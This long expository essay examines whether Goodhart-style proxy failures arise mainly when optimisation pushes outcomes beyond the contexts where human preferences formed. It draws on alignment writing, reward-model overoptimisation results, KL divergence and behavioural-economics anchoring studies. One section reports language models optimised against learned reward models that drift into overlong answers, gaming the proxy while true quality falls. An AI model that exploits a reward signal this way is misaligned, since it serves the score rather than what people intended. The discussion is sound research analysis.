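# Optimisation outside the contexts where preferences formed, as a predictor of proxy failure

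## What does the claim say, and which ideas does it rest on?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target, which is something people want but cannot easily measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for education, and websites use clicks as a proxy for interest. A proxy may track its target well for years and then stop tracking it once somebody starts trying to raise the proxy. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. His original statement, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that a statistical pattern seen in past data will "tend to collapse" when somebody relies on it to control events. In looser, popular versions of the law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

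For example, trainers at Marine Life gave dolphins fish for bringing up rubbish from their pool. The dolphins got the same amount of fish for a small piece as for a large one, and one of them, Kelly, learned to tear the rubbish up and hand it over bit by bit. The trainers' target was a clean pool, and their proxy was the number of pieces delivered. As long as the dolphins brought rubbish up whole, a higher count meant a cleaner pool. Once Kelly had learned to make several pieces out of one, the count could rise without the pool getting any cleaner. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, an essay on how AI systems might learn human values, Charlie Steiner points to the obvious remedy of inspecting the whole pool before giving out fish, which he calls simple but not easy.

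### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The claim is that proxies fail mainly because optimisation produces states of the world unlike those in which people formed their preferences. The range of situations in which people form their preferences is their preference context. Within it, their preferences reliably guide their choices and allow others to predict those choices. People usually pick their proxies there too, having noticed that proxy and target rise and fall together. Optimisation selects for a high proxy score, and the harder it selects, the more it tends to produce states unlike any in that context. In such states, proxy and target may no longer rise and fall together, and people's preferences may give them no clear guidance about the result.

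"Mainly" can mean two things here. The strong form of the claim is that most proxy failures happen in states outside the preference context. The weak form is that a proxy is more likely to fail the further a state lies from the situations in which people's preferences formed. Either can be true without the other. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that organisations optimise a thousand proxies in familiar situations and one in twenty fails, while they optimise twenty proxies in unfamiliar situations and half fail. The risk is then ten times higher in unfamiliar situations, so the weak form holds. But only ten of the sixty failures happen there, so the strong form is false. Conversely, if nearly all hard optimisation took place in unfamiliar situations, most failures would occur there even if the failure rate were the same everywhere.

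The known cases seem to count against the strong form. Steiner, who is sympathetic to the ideas behind the claim, observes that in most examples of Goodhart's law, people were plainly wrong about what behaviour the proxy would produce. Kelly's trainers, for example, did not expect torn rubbish, but they were never unsure whether they wanted it. However, the well-known examples are not a representative sample. Failures tend to become well known when everyone can see that they are failures, which requires people to have clear preferences about the outcome. Cases in which people could not tell whether things had gone wrong would seldom become well known, however common they were.

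### Four varieties of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They divide these effects into four varieties, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the target rises less than the proxy would lead one to expect. In extremal Goodhart, selection moves outcomes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the person who relies on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its connection with the target, as when a teacher raises marks by altering them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse.

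Kelly's case is adversarial. It resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the (perhaps legendary) people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. So the usual introduction to Goodhart's law illustrates a kind of failure that does little to support the claim, because an agent that wants fish can exploit a loose rule even in a pool its trainers see every day.

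The argument rests on regressional and extremal Goodhart because they require only selection. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with a regulator who sets a threshold and admits only those states of a system whose proxy score reaches it. The regulator does not tamper with anything, and nobody else is trying to game the rule. Raising the threshold is one way to increase optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly outcomes are selected for a high proxy score, and is enough to produce both effects. These two varieties are not fully separate from the other two, since an adversary can push a system into an extremal failure or make a regressional one worse.

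Of the two varieties, only extremal Goodhart depends on the situation being unfamiliar. Regressional Goodhart occurs wherever a proxy is inexact, and in the simplest cases optimising the proxy still improves the target, though by less than hoped. Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart as a contrast between worlds where the proxy takes an extreme value and the ordinary worlds where somebody observed its relation to the goal. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Anyone who estimates storm damage from those readings will underestimate it.

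That example also shows that extremal Goodhart supports only part of the claim. In the definition, "ordinary" refers to the conditions under which someone checked the proxy. A gale is outside those conditions for the instrument, but it is within the contexts where people's preferences formed, because people have lived through gales and know what they think of the damage. To get from "the proxy has left the region where it worked" to "people's preferences have left the region where they work", the claim also needs the idea that preferences have such a region.

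Steiner and the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong have developed that idea. They hold that human preferences are under-defined. An observer can build several reasonable models of what a person wants, and these models roughly agree about everyday life but disagree in sufficiently odd circumstances. The preferences' domain of validity is the set of circumstances where the models roughly agree. Steiner comes closest to stating the whole claim. He restates the standard argument that optimising even a very good proxy is likely to drive the world into states where proxy and values diverge, but he objects to its assumption that there is one true set of values to diverge from. He expects to find "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down" far from ordinary life. In a reply to a reader, he credits the core of this view to Armstrong. The view is a philosophical position about what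 preferences are, and Steiner's essay supports it with argument and illustration rather than measurements.

### Reward models and the two ways of optimising against them

Measurements do exist for one kind of proxy, the reward model, which developers use to train language models. Its purpose is to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. To build one, a developer gives a language model a prompt and collects two answers, and a human labeller reads both and marks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, the developer trains a second network, usually a language model modified to return a single number in place of text, so that the answer people preferred gets the higher number. In the usual design, the gap between the two scores fixes the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

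$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to about 88. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

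The reward model's training distribution consists of the outputs that labellers compared. The trained model will score any text, including text unlike anything the labellers read, and the score doesn't indicate whether the text resembles the training data.

Developers can optimise against this score in two main ways. Both start from a policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy before any optimisation is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and each round starts from the updated policy. Best-of-n is a cruder method that draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.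 A larger n means more optimisation pressure.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied both methods at OpenAI. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. They found overoptimisation, the stage at which the true score falls as the proxy score keeps rising, and they expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training distribution, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then favour answers far past the length at which extra words help. They had seen optimised models do this in other experiments.

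This supports the claim less than it may seem to. An overlong answer lies outside the reward model's training distribution, but a reader who wanted two sentences and got two pages is in a situation they recognise. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. The gold model could not have shown such a mismatch anyway, because it gives every text a score, as the smaller models do, and so has no equivalent of a person who no longer knows what to prefer. Experiments of this design can test whether proxies break down away from their training data, but not whether human preferences break down as well.

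### What KL divergence measures

To put a figure on how far optimisation has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Take an answer from the optimised policy, divide the probability that this policy gives it by the probability that the reference policy gave it, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the optimised policy's answers:

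$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If a policy produced only answers from a set that makes up 1 per cent of the reference policy's output, in the same relative proportions, it would be log 100, or about 4.6, nats from the reference policy.

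For best-of-n the figure follows from n alone. Rank every answer by the share u of the reference policy's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls at u with density $n u^{n-1}$, since any of the n draws may be the winner and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n from the factor n, and −(n − 1)/n from the power of u. So, if no two answers tie,

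$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0 nats when n = 1, because there is no selection. With n = 100 it gives about 3.6 nats. This is less than the 4.6 nats for choosing only from the top 1 per cent, because the best of a hundred draws falls outside the top 1 per cent more than a third of the time. With n = 10,000 it gives about 8.2 nats, so drawing a hundred times as many answers adds only 4.6 nats. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used n = 60,000 and reached about 10 nats.

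KL divergence is convenient, but Gao and colleagues give reasons, even within their own setting, to be cautious about treating it as the distance that the claim is about. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so equal KL does not mean that the two methods optimised equally hard. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without raising either score. A small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a good deal while adding little KL.

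KL divergence measures distance from the reference policy. This is a fair guide to distance from the reward model's training distribution when the compared answers came from that policy, as they did in these experiments, but a much poorer guide to distance from the context in which anyone's preferences formed. A model that answered every question in rhyming couplets would be many nats from its reference policy, yet its readers could easily decide whether they liked it. Conversely, suppose optimisation raises the share of answers that readers have no means of judging from one in a thousand to one in twenty and changes nothing else. The divergence would be about 0.15 nats, which is less than the formula gives for choosing the better of two drafts.

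## In what sense do human preferences belong to the contexts where they formed?

Steiner's account starts from how one person works out what another wants. The observer builds a simplified model of the world in which the other person is an agent with aims and a set of possible actions, then looks for the aims that best explain what that person does. The result depends on the choice of model as well as the behaviour. For example, one observer may say that a reluctant addict wants heroin, while another says that he doesn't want it and can't stop. Steiner points out that the two may agree on all the raw facts.

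On this view, preferences are parts of models, and attributing one to someone makes sense to the extent that it helps predict their behaviour. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if treating the person as an agent who has it reliably predicts their choices across many contexts, especially those they can expect to meet. His example is a preference for two bananas over one. Even if a man sincerely says he prefers two, the preference is not competent if his answer changes with the order of the arguments or the wording of the question and the preference explains nothing else about him. A man who has only ever had one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how he has reacted to getting one.

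Steiner suggests a rough way to score this:

$$\text{competence} = \text{bits of prediction gained} - \text{bits needed to describe the model}$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person makes 100 choices between two options, and that an observer with no model could only guess by tossing a coin. A simple model that predicts each choice with 90 per cent confidence, and is right nine times in ten, saves about 53 bits in total compared with guessing. If the model takes 20 bits to describe, subtracting them leaves a score of 33. A more elaborate model with a list of exceptions is right 19 times in 20 and saves 71 bits, but it takes 60 bits to describe and so scores only 11. Over 1,000 choices of the same kind, the elaborate model scores higher, with 654 against 511. So the preferences an observer attributes to someone depend on how many choices, and which ones, the observer tries to predict.

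This gives a fairly exact sense in which a preference belongs to a context. A situation nobody has faced yet adds no choices to the sum. The model may still make a prediction about it, but the only evidence for that prediction is the model's success elsewhere.

The score alone can't identify a person's preferences, though. The best predictor of a person might be a model of their nerves and muscles that contains no preferences, so Steiner restricts the search to models that are "agent-shaped". He admits that he can't define these without "magic", his word for a step that should be possible but that nobody yet knows how to carry out. The models also have to allow for human limits. Some physically possible actions would cure cancer, and Steiner doesn't take them, but it would be wrong to infer that he favours cancer. For now, much of the procedure therefore depends on common sense. A high score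 also doesn't make a preference important, since people can be perfectly consistent about which fruit they prefer while being vague and inconsistent about something they hold dear.

### Where a preference stops applying

Steiner compares preferences with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is a regularity that works well within certain limits, which physicists call its domain of validity. It is not fundamental physics, nor a complete explanation of a gas.

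Steiner considers two ways of applying this idea to preferences. One is to attach the limit to a single model, as a textbook might warn that Newtonian mechanics is not valid above a tenth of the speed of light. Such a warning is simple to use, but somebody has to know the limit beforehand, and nobody has written such warnings for models of people. The other is to rely on agreement among many models, as in the definition given earlier, and to trust them less the more they disagree. He finds this second way easier to reason with.

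The models have to agree about the person's preferences. Two models may predict exactly the same behaviour everywhere and still contradict each other in some situations about what the person wants. In Steiner's terms, those situations lie outside the domain.

It follows that the domain of validity and the preference context are different regions, although the claim needs them to overlap. The addict's ordinary Tuesday is familiar to him, yet reasonable models disagree about what he wants on it. Nobody has ever suffocated on Mars, but all reasonable models of any human being agree that the person would not want to. There is still some reason to expect overlap, because observers fit their models to choices that people have actually made. Observers reject a model that is badly wrong about everyday choices, while one that is wrong about situations nobody has met can survive. This suggests that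 agreement between models tends to fade with distance from the preference context, with many exceptions in both directions.

The size of the domain also depends on which models count as reasonable. If an observer admits enough eccentric models, the models will agree about nothing. Steiner answers that people have preferences about this too, which he calls meta-preferences. They cover how others should interpret us, which of our desires we endorse, and how to settle conflicts among those desires. For instance, he likes dancing and the taste of sugar, but "like" rests on a different model in each case, since dancing is a way to spend part of a day and a taste is a passing sensation. A planner that combined the two badly might keep him at home eating sugar for the rest of his life. He is sure this would be wrong, and his certainty is evidence about how he wants the two combined. An observer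 has to infer meta-preferences from words and actions, as with any other preference, so the method partly relies on its own results. Steiner accepts this circularity and thinks it harmless. He also grants that where such a learning process ends up depends on where it starts.

### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner uses the term Absolute Goodhart for the standard picture, in which a proxy fails by diverging from a person's one true set of values. This picture makes AI systems that learn human values look hopeless, because anything they learn is only a more complicated proxy.

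His alternative, Relative Goodhart, drops the fixed standard and compares one model of a person's values with other reasonable models, especially those the person finds obvious when talking the matter over. Goodhart's law then means that pushing the world to be extremely good by one interpretation of our values often makes it bad by others. In easy cases the change makes no difference. In every sensible model of Kelly's trainers, they want a clean pool, so we can safely speak as though they had true values about it.

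The two pictures differ when the models disagree. On the absolute picture, some strange state of the world might be wonderful by our true values even though nobody can tell. Steiner denies that any such state exists. The pictures also call for different ways of handling disagreement. If one model were correct and we didn't know which, it would make sense to give each a probability and take the average, and then a single model that rated a state extremely highly could outweigh nine that gave it middling ratings. If no model is uniquely correct, that reason for averaging disappears. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic models. He treats this caution as one of his meta-preferences, because he doesn't want anyone to act on a model that shows him in bliss when the situation makes no sense under other reasonable models of him.

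One reader suggested to Steiner a simpler wording, that people have many preferences and these conflict more in strange situations, as when someone who dislikes killing and likes saving lives imagines having to kill one person to save several. Steiner accepted this, but said he has in mind something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions of a person, not a couple of dozen inner characters who bargain with one another. Conflict alone doesn't show that a situation is unfamiliar, however. The same reader remarked that he thinks about his conflicting preferences every day, and Steiner himself gives the example of wanting bacon and wanting to stay slim, both of which are competent preferences.

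Relative Goodhart adds the idea that preferences, like proxies, have a region where they work, which the storm gauge and the overlong answers could not show. But this idea could also make the claim true by definition. If "outside the domain" means "where reasonable models of our values disagree", and "failure" means "good by one model and bad by others", then failures can only happen outside the domain. For the claim to be empirical, we need a way to measure how far a state lies from the preference context without relying on that disagreement.

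### Concepts that split

Armstrong approaches the same problem through "model splintering", which happens when someone moves from one imperfect model of the world to another and an idea from the old model becomes ambiguous or no longer works. A chemist who treats all gases as ideal can speak simply of a litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure. Once the chemist adopts equations that treat different gases differently, that description covers a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and many other things. Values can splinter too. People who once cared about "honour" now have several narrower ideas in its place, and they can't work out from their old attachment to honour how much to care about each. Steiner borrows the term from Armstrong, who describes Goodhart's law as model splintering for values.

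Armstrong distinguishes two situations that can look alike. In the first, people have real preferences but haven't expressed them in enough detail, so asking more questions helps. In the second, the preferences themselves are under-defined, and more questions won't be enough because people have no settled answer to report. The claim that preferences belong to the contexts where they formed is about the second situation, but many of the failures people cite as evidence for it may be examples of the first.

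A comment on Armstrong's essay brings out another difference. Suppose an image classifier is trained only on black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour. A white cat is outside its training distribution, and the classifier will probably mislabel it. But no concept has splintered, because the classifier still works with the same pixels and the same two labels, and a person looking at the picture can still see a cat. The commenter therefore thought the link between splintering and unfamiliar inputs was weak. Armstrong replied that lessons from one problem may well carry over to the other. That may be right about remedies, but it doesn't help determine which of the two problems caused a given failure.

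### Moral theories on the same track

The best-known illustration of preferences diverging far from the contexts where they formed is *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, an essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published in 2018 on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins by noting that arm strength and grip strength are correlated, but that the person with the strongest arms usually doesn't have the strongest grip. The word "strong" is clear in most comparisons and becomes ambiguous only between two people who are both very strong.

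Alexander thinks that "happiness" works the same way. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the Scandinavian countries come out happiest. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. A child learns the word from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and these cases fit several definitions equally well. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts, agree on 99.9 per cent of questions and never notice the difference. They will both say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, but they may disagree about whether it is happier than Finland.

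He then makes the same argument about morality. Utilitarianism, religious ethics and an ethics of rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. People learned their morality from cases like these, and any theory that got them wrong would seem implausible. Taken to extremes, however, the theories recommend entirely different worlds. Alexander drops the comparison with strength here, because a man with the strongest arms at least has a good grip, whereas the utilitarian's ideal universe might be an abomination to the religious believer. He instead compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, where it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes, and then run to opposite ends of the region.

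This is the same idea as Relative Goodhart, but Alexander adds that the disagreement can arise within one person, not only between people with different theories. He writes that his own moral sense tells him to follow all the lines at once, and that past West Oakland each destination repels him because it is so far from the others.

But his happiness example supports the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar less well than his morality example does. Finland and Costa Rica are ordinary countries where millions of people lead ordinary lives. They are hard to compare because their overall happiness is similar but differs in kind, and that can happen anywhere. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, a reply to the essay, goes further and denies that meaning and positive emotion rise together. It argues that the most meaningful lives involve a constant fight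 against adversity, so people trade one for the other across the whole range, not only at the extremes. If that is right, the things we call "happiness" diverge even in ordinary life, and at least some of our everyday concepts were already ambiguous before anyone applied them to unusual cases.

### What an annoying noise is worth

Psychologists have tested directly whether people bring settled preferences to ordinary choices. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) reports the most cited experiments. In one, 55 business students saw six products, including computer accessories, wine, chocolates and books, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. A random device decided which answer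 would count for a possible real purchase, so it was in the students' interest to answer honestly.

Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest, although the digits should have made no difference. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest digits offered an average of $56, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet whatever their digits, the vast majority of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the lesser one.

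The students might have partly remembered the products' market prices, so Ariely and colleagues also tested a sound, which nobody buys. They played a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked another about 50 cents, and asked a third nothing. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, over nine rounds with real money. People who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10, and the gap did not close over the rounds. Within each group, however, people consistently asked for more when the sound was longer.

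The researchers call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They propose that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, say $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine. An arbitrary number can determine where in that range the first choice falls, and the person then keeps later choices consistent with it. A version of the experiment with three different sounds, each with a different suggested price, fits this explanation. By the third sound, everybody had considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, but those who had started with 90 still asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 asked for 45.

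A market did not correct the prices either. When 53 students bid against one another in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening, bids within each group drew closer together. But groups that had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents a sound, while groups that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents.

These results appear to count against the claim. Wine and chocolate are well inside the contexts where anyone's preferences formed, and if a social security number can double what people will pay for them, then preferences are unreliable guides inside those contexts as well as outside them. There are two reasons not to draw that conclusion.

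In a further experiment with longer sounds and higher pay, students with high social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average to listen, and students with low ones asked for $3.55. But the number had no detectable effect on how they afterwards ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk they had bought was spoiled. They seem to have known quite well how much they disliked the sound, but not how much money that dislike was worth. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by the same researchers, describes stronger cases, in which people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad. The experiments on prices don't show this.

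The other reason is that the effect on prices is less certain than it looked. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure with common market goods and found only very weak effects. With simple lotteries they found none. A separate replication of the experiment with the 30-second scream produced an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculated that the replication was compatible with an effect as large as 0.64, and so could not distinguish a sizeable effect from none. Maniadis and two co-authors later pooled 53 studies of this kind and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early papers had reported. Paying participants according to their answers made no discernible difference.

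So arbitrary numbers probably do affect what people will pay for familiar things, but by less than the keyboard prices imply. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that choices between lotteries may be relatively stable because people are fairly used to taking risks with money. This is only weak evidence that familiarity makes preferences more stable, because it explains an effect that failed to appear, and people are used to chocolate too.

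For proxies built from human judgements, the form of the question may matter as much as the setting. Stated prices include an arbitrary component that rankings largely avoid, which favours reward models because they learn from rankings. However, the rankings that held steady in the shop experiment were between two wines or two computer accessories. Labellers often have to choose between a short, accurate answer and a longer, friendlier one, which is closer to comparing Finland with Costa Rica.

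### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott read this kind of evidence differently. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences all along but don't always act on them. When a task is unfamiliar, their choices show various biases. With enough practice and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

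Under Plott's hypothesis, people also choose less reliably in unfamiliar situations, but for a different reason. If he is right, people's preferences still apply in such a situation, but people need time to become familiar with it. More experience could then reveal and correct a proxy failure there.

The evidence is mostly against Plott's hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls a series of experiments that he and his colleagues ran in the late 1990s and early 2000s to test it. They found that violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of consistent choice under risk, often persisted after repeated practice for real money, sometimes in markets. The experiment with nine rounds of noise also counts against the hypothesis. But that session lasted about 25 minutes, and a defender of Plott could fairly reply that most of what we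 know about our own tastes took longer to learn.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman raised a different objection, that the hypothesis treats rational choice as needing no explanation and uses psychology only to explain errors. He compared this with studying accurate vision and optical illusions as if they were separate subjects. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and in clear air the same cue helps them judge correctly. If preferences work like that, people in strange conditions would keep reacting through the same mechanisms and with the same conviction, even when their reactions no longer track anything they care about.

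But in 2015 emails that Sugden prints, Kahneman argued that although people's choices depend on context, they also have preferences about the context in which they choose. Most people, he thought, feel more truly themselves when they are calm and have had time to reflect. As an example, he described informally asking people, one question after the other, whether they would buy another theatre ticket if they had lost theirs, and whether they would buy one if they had lost the same amount in cash. People who had said no to the ticket question often changed to yes when asked about the cash. Those who answered the cash question first said yes and did not change their answer. People seemed to regard their answer about cash as the better guide to what they wanted.

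This is very close to Steiner's meta-preferences, and another of Kahneman's examples illustrates their limits. He also confronted people with their conflicting answers to a problem about a deadly disease, which describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. They were "dumbfounded", in his word, and had no sense that one description revealed their real preference. Kahneman says this observation was informal. If it holds, people can have no underlying preference to settle the question when two descriptions of the same outcome lead them to different answers, even without optimisation or anything physically strange in the outcome. Sugden is more sceptical than Kahneman about how often people can name the context that shows their true preference, and doubts the idea of a true self.

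### Can preferences travel?

The discussion so far treats preferences as fixed while the world changes. But people also think about new situations and extend their values to cover them, and if they can do this well enough, distance from the contexts where their preferences formed matters less. Armstrong describes moral development as a process in which people start with a partial list of rules of thumb, meet cases that the rules don't fit, and use further rules of thumb to decide which extensions are sensible. Some philosophers see this as discovering moral facts and others see it as construction. Either way, he argues, nobody has a finished system to approximate, so it is more useful to study the individual steps. Many steps may never be necessary, since we don't need to know how to treat a race of willing slaves, for example, if we never create one.

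Alexander is more pessimistic about where the steps lead. He thinks it may be impossible in principle to find a moral rule that, when followed far enough, doesn't depart from large parts of what we mean by morality. He limits this to people who, like him, think morality is a matter of our own conceptions. Anyone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions can try to do what is right, however repugnant it seems. The claim about preference contexts is limited in the same way. It concerns what people want and can recognise as what they want, so a moral realist could accept all of it while denying that it has any bearing on what is good.

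Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, questioned whether people can stay within familiar situations. Commenting on the last of Steiner's essays on the subject, he said we implicitly trust our own future preferences in strange situations because we have little else to rely on. Steiner disagreed. He wouldn't trust his own evaluations of a strange situation, least of all one that someone had chosen because it made his evaluations come out strangely. He would want a trustworthy AI system to examine such situations and then avoid them. Byrnes answered that sometimes every available option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. He agreed that situations chosen by an adversary are a serious problem.

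Byrnes's point is right but incomplete. Novelty alone can't be the danger, or every generation would have lost track of what it valued. Someone seeing a telephone for the first time had never made choices about telephones, but knew what it was like to miss an absent friend. The account still needs a way to distinguish novelty that existing preferences can accommodate from novelty that makes reasonable models of those preferences conflict. Counting the differences between a new state and old ones won't provide that distinction.

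Alex Turner, who also works on AI alignment, gives an example of a preference that seems to have survived a large change of context. In an imagined dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, he considers the argument that any imperfect representation of someone's values will produce terrible results under strong optimisation. Turner presumably cares about his brother imperfectly, yet he is confident that if he became far more intelligent, he would not bring about a future his brother would hate. Care for relatives evolved in an environment radically different from the modern one, and it still works today. Turner concludes that arguments of this kind have a real problem and seem wrong in many cases, though he has since called his presentation somewhat confused.

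Much of his evidence is introspection about a situation he has never been in, and Steiner distrusts that kind of judgement. The survival of family affection is better evidence because anyone can observe it. It shows that a preference can outlast a great change in circumstances, perhaps because the things it concerns, such as a brother's health, safety and company, have changed much less.

The example counts more against Absolute Goodhart than against Steiner, who wants to land somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that one could reasonably attribute to people and doesn't think anyone has to hit a single point. A loving brother's idea of a good life for his sibling would usually fall inside that blob. Turner also concedes that if he rated a vast number of plans for improving himself and took the one with the highest rating, it would not be the best plan and might be worse than doing nothing.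 He trusts himself with his brother's future partly because he would never choose a plan that way. Family affection had to survive a change of surroundings, but nobody had searched for the surroundings in which it would go most wrong.

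## How does selecting on a proxy lead away from familiar cases, and when does that do harm?

Picking the highest score from a large pool leads to an unfamiliar case even if nobody is looking for one, because a score that high is rare. If the scores of 10,000 candidates follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be almost four standard deviations above the mean. Someone who had studied a few hundred ordinary candidates would almost certainly have seen nobody like that. Whether the winner then disappoints depends on how the proxy relates to the target at such extreme scores.

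### A proxy with noise in it

In the simplest model of regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant use, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise from a normal distribution (the bell curve). For example, an employer might want ability but see only an interview score, which is ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the employer interviews 100 people and hires the top scorer, that person's score will be about 3.5 on average and their ability about 1.8. With 10,000 people, the averages are about 5.4 and 2.7.

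To see why ability comes to half the score, look for a number k that makes the difference X − k(X + Z) uncorrelated with the score. Luck is independent of ability, so the covariance of X with the score is just Var(X). The variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The difference therefore has a covariance with the score of Var(X) − k[Var(X) + Var(Z)], which is zero when

$$k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

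Normal variables like these are independent when they are uncorrelated, so an employer who knows the score learns nothing about the difference. The expected ability of someone who scored u is therefore ku. Statisticians call k a shrinkage factor. Here it is one half, but it would be a quarter if luck had three times the variance of ability.

The employer will be disappointed on average because k is below 1. But k is also above 0, so a higher score always means higher expected ability, and interviewing more people always helps. Yudkowsky's Arbital encyclopaedia entry *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with observing that in such cases the option with the highest visible score is the best choice and will probably yield a very high value of the target.

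If the employer could see ability directly, they could hire someone with an ability of 2.5 from 100 people, or 3.9 from 10,000. Choosing by interview score gets about 71 per cent of that whatever the size of the pool, so the loss grows from 0.7 to 1.1. The top scorer of 10,000 is exceptional in both ability and luck, and far from anyone the employer usually meets, but is still the best person to hire. That distance from ordinary cases does no harm here because score and ability are related in the same way everywhere.

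### A relation that bends

In a version without the noise, the proxy x follows a standard normal distribution and the target is x − 0.2x². The proxy could be the length of an answer, as in the example of the overlong answers.

This looks like a much better proxy than the interview. For a symmetrical bell curve x and x² are uncorrelated, so the covariance of proxy and target is 1, and since x² has a variance of 2, the variance of the target is 1 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.08. The correlation is 1/√1.08, or about 0.96. The interview's correlation with ability is only 0.71. Yet the better-correlated proxy is the one that fails under strong selection:

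| Best of | Interview: score | Interview: ability | Bent relation: proxy | Bent relation: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.87 |

The target peaks at 1.25, where x is 2.5, and selecting from more than a few hundred candidates overshoots that point. With ten million candidates, the expected target would be about −0.3, which is worse than the −0.2 expected from picking a candidate at random.

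Someone who studied ordinary cases would have had little warning. The straight line that fits them best is x − 0.2, and the target differs from it by 0.2(1 − x²), which is at most 0.2 for the two thirds of cases within one standard deviation of the average. The curvature accounts for only 7 per cent of the target's variance. But for the case with the highest x out of 10,000, the line predicts about 3.65, which is 2.8 too high.

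Real measurements of a target are also noisy. If an analyst had 30 cases and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of the bend would have a standard error of about 0.13, so an estimate near the true value of −0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would fall to about 0.02, and an analyst who thought to fit a curve would find the bend.

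Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure "model insufficiency". Their example is a model that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed region. They distinguish this from a change of regime, where a different rule applies outside that region. For example, wind speed changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

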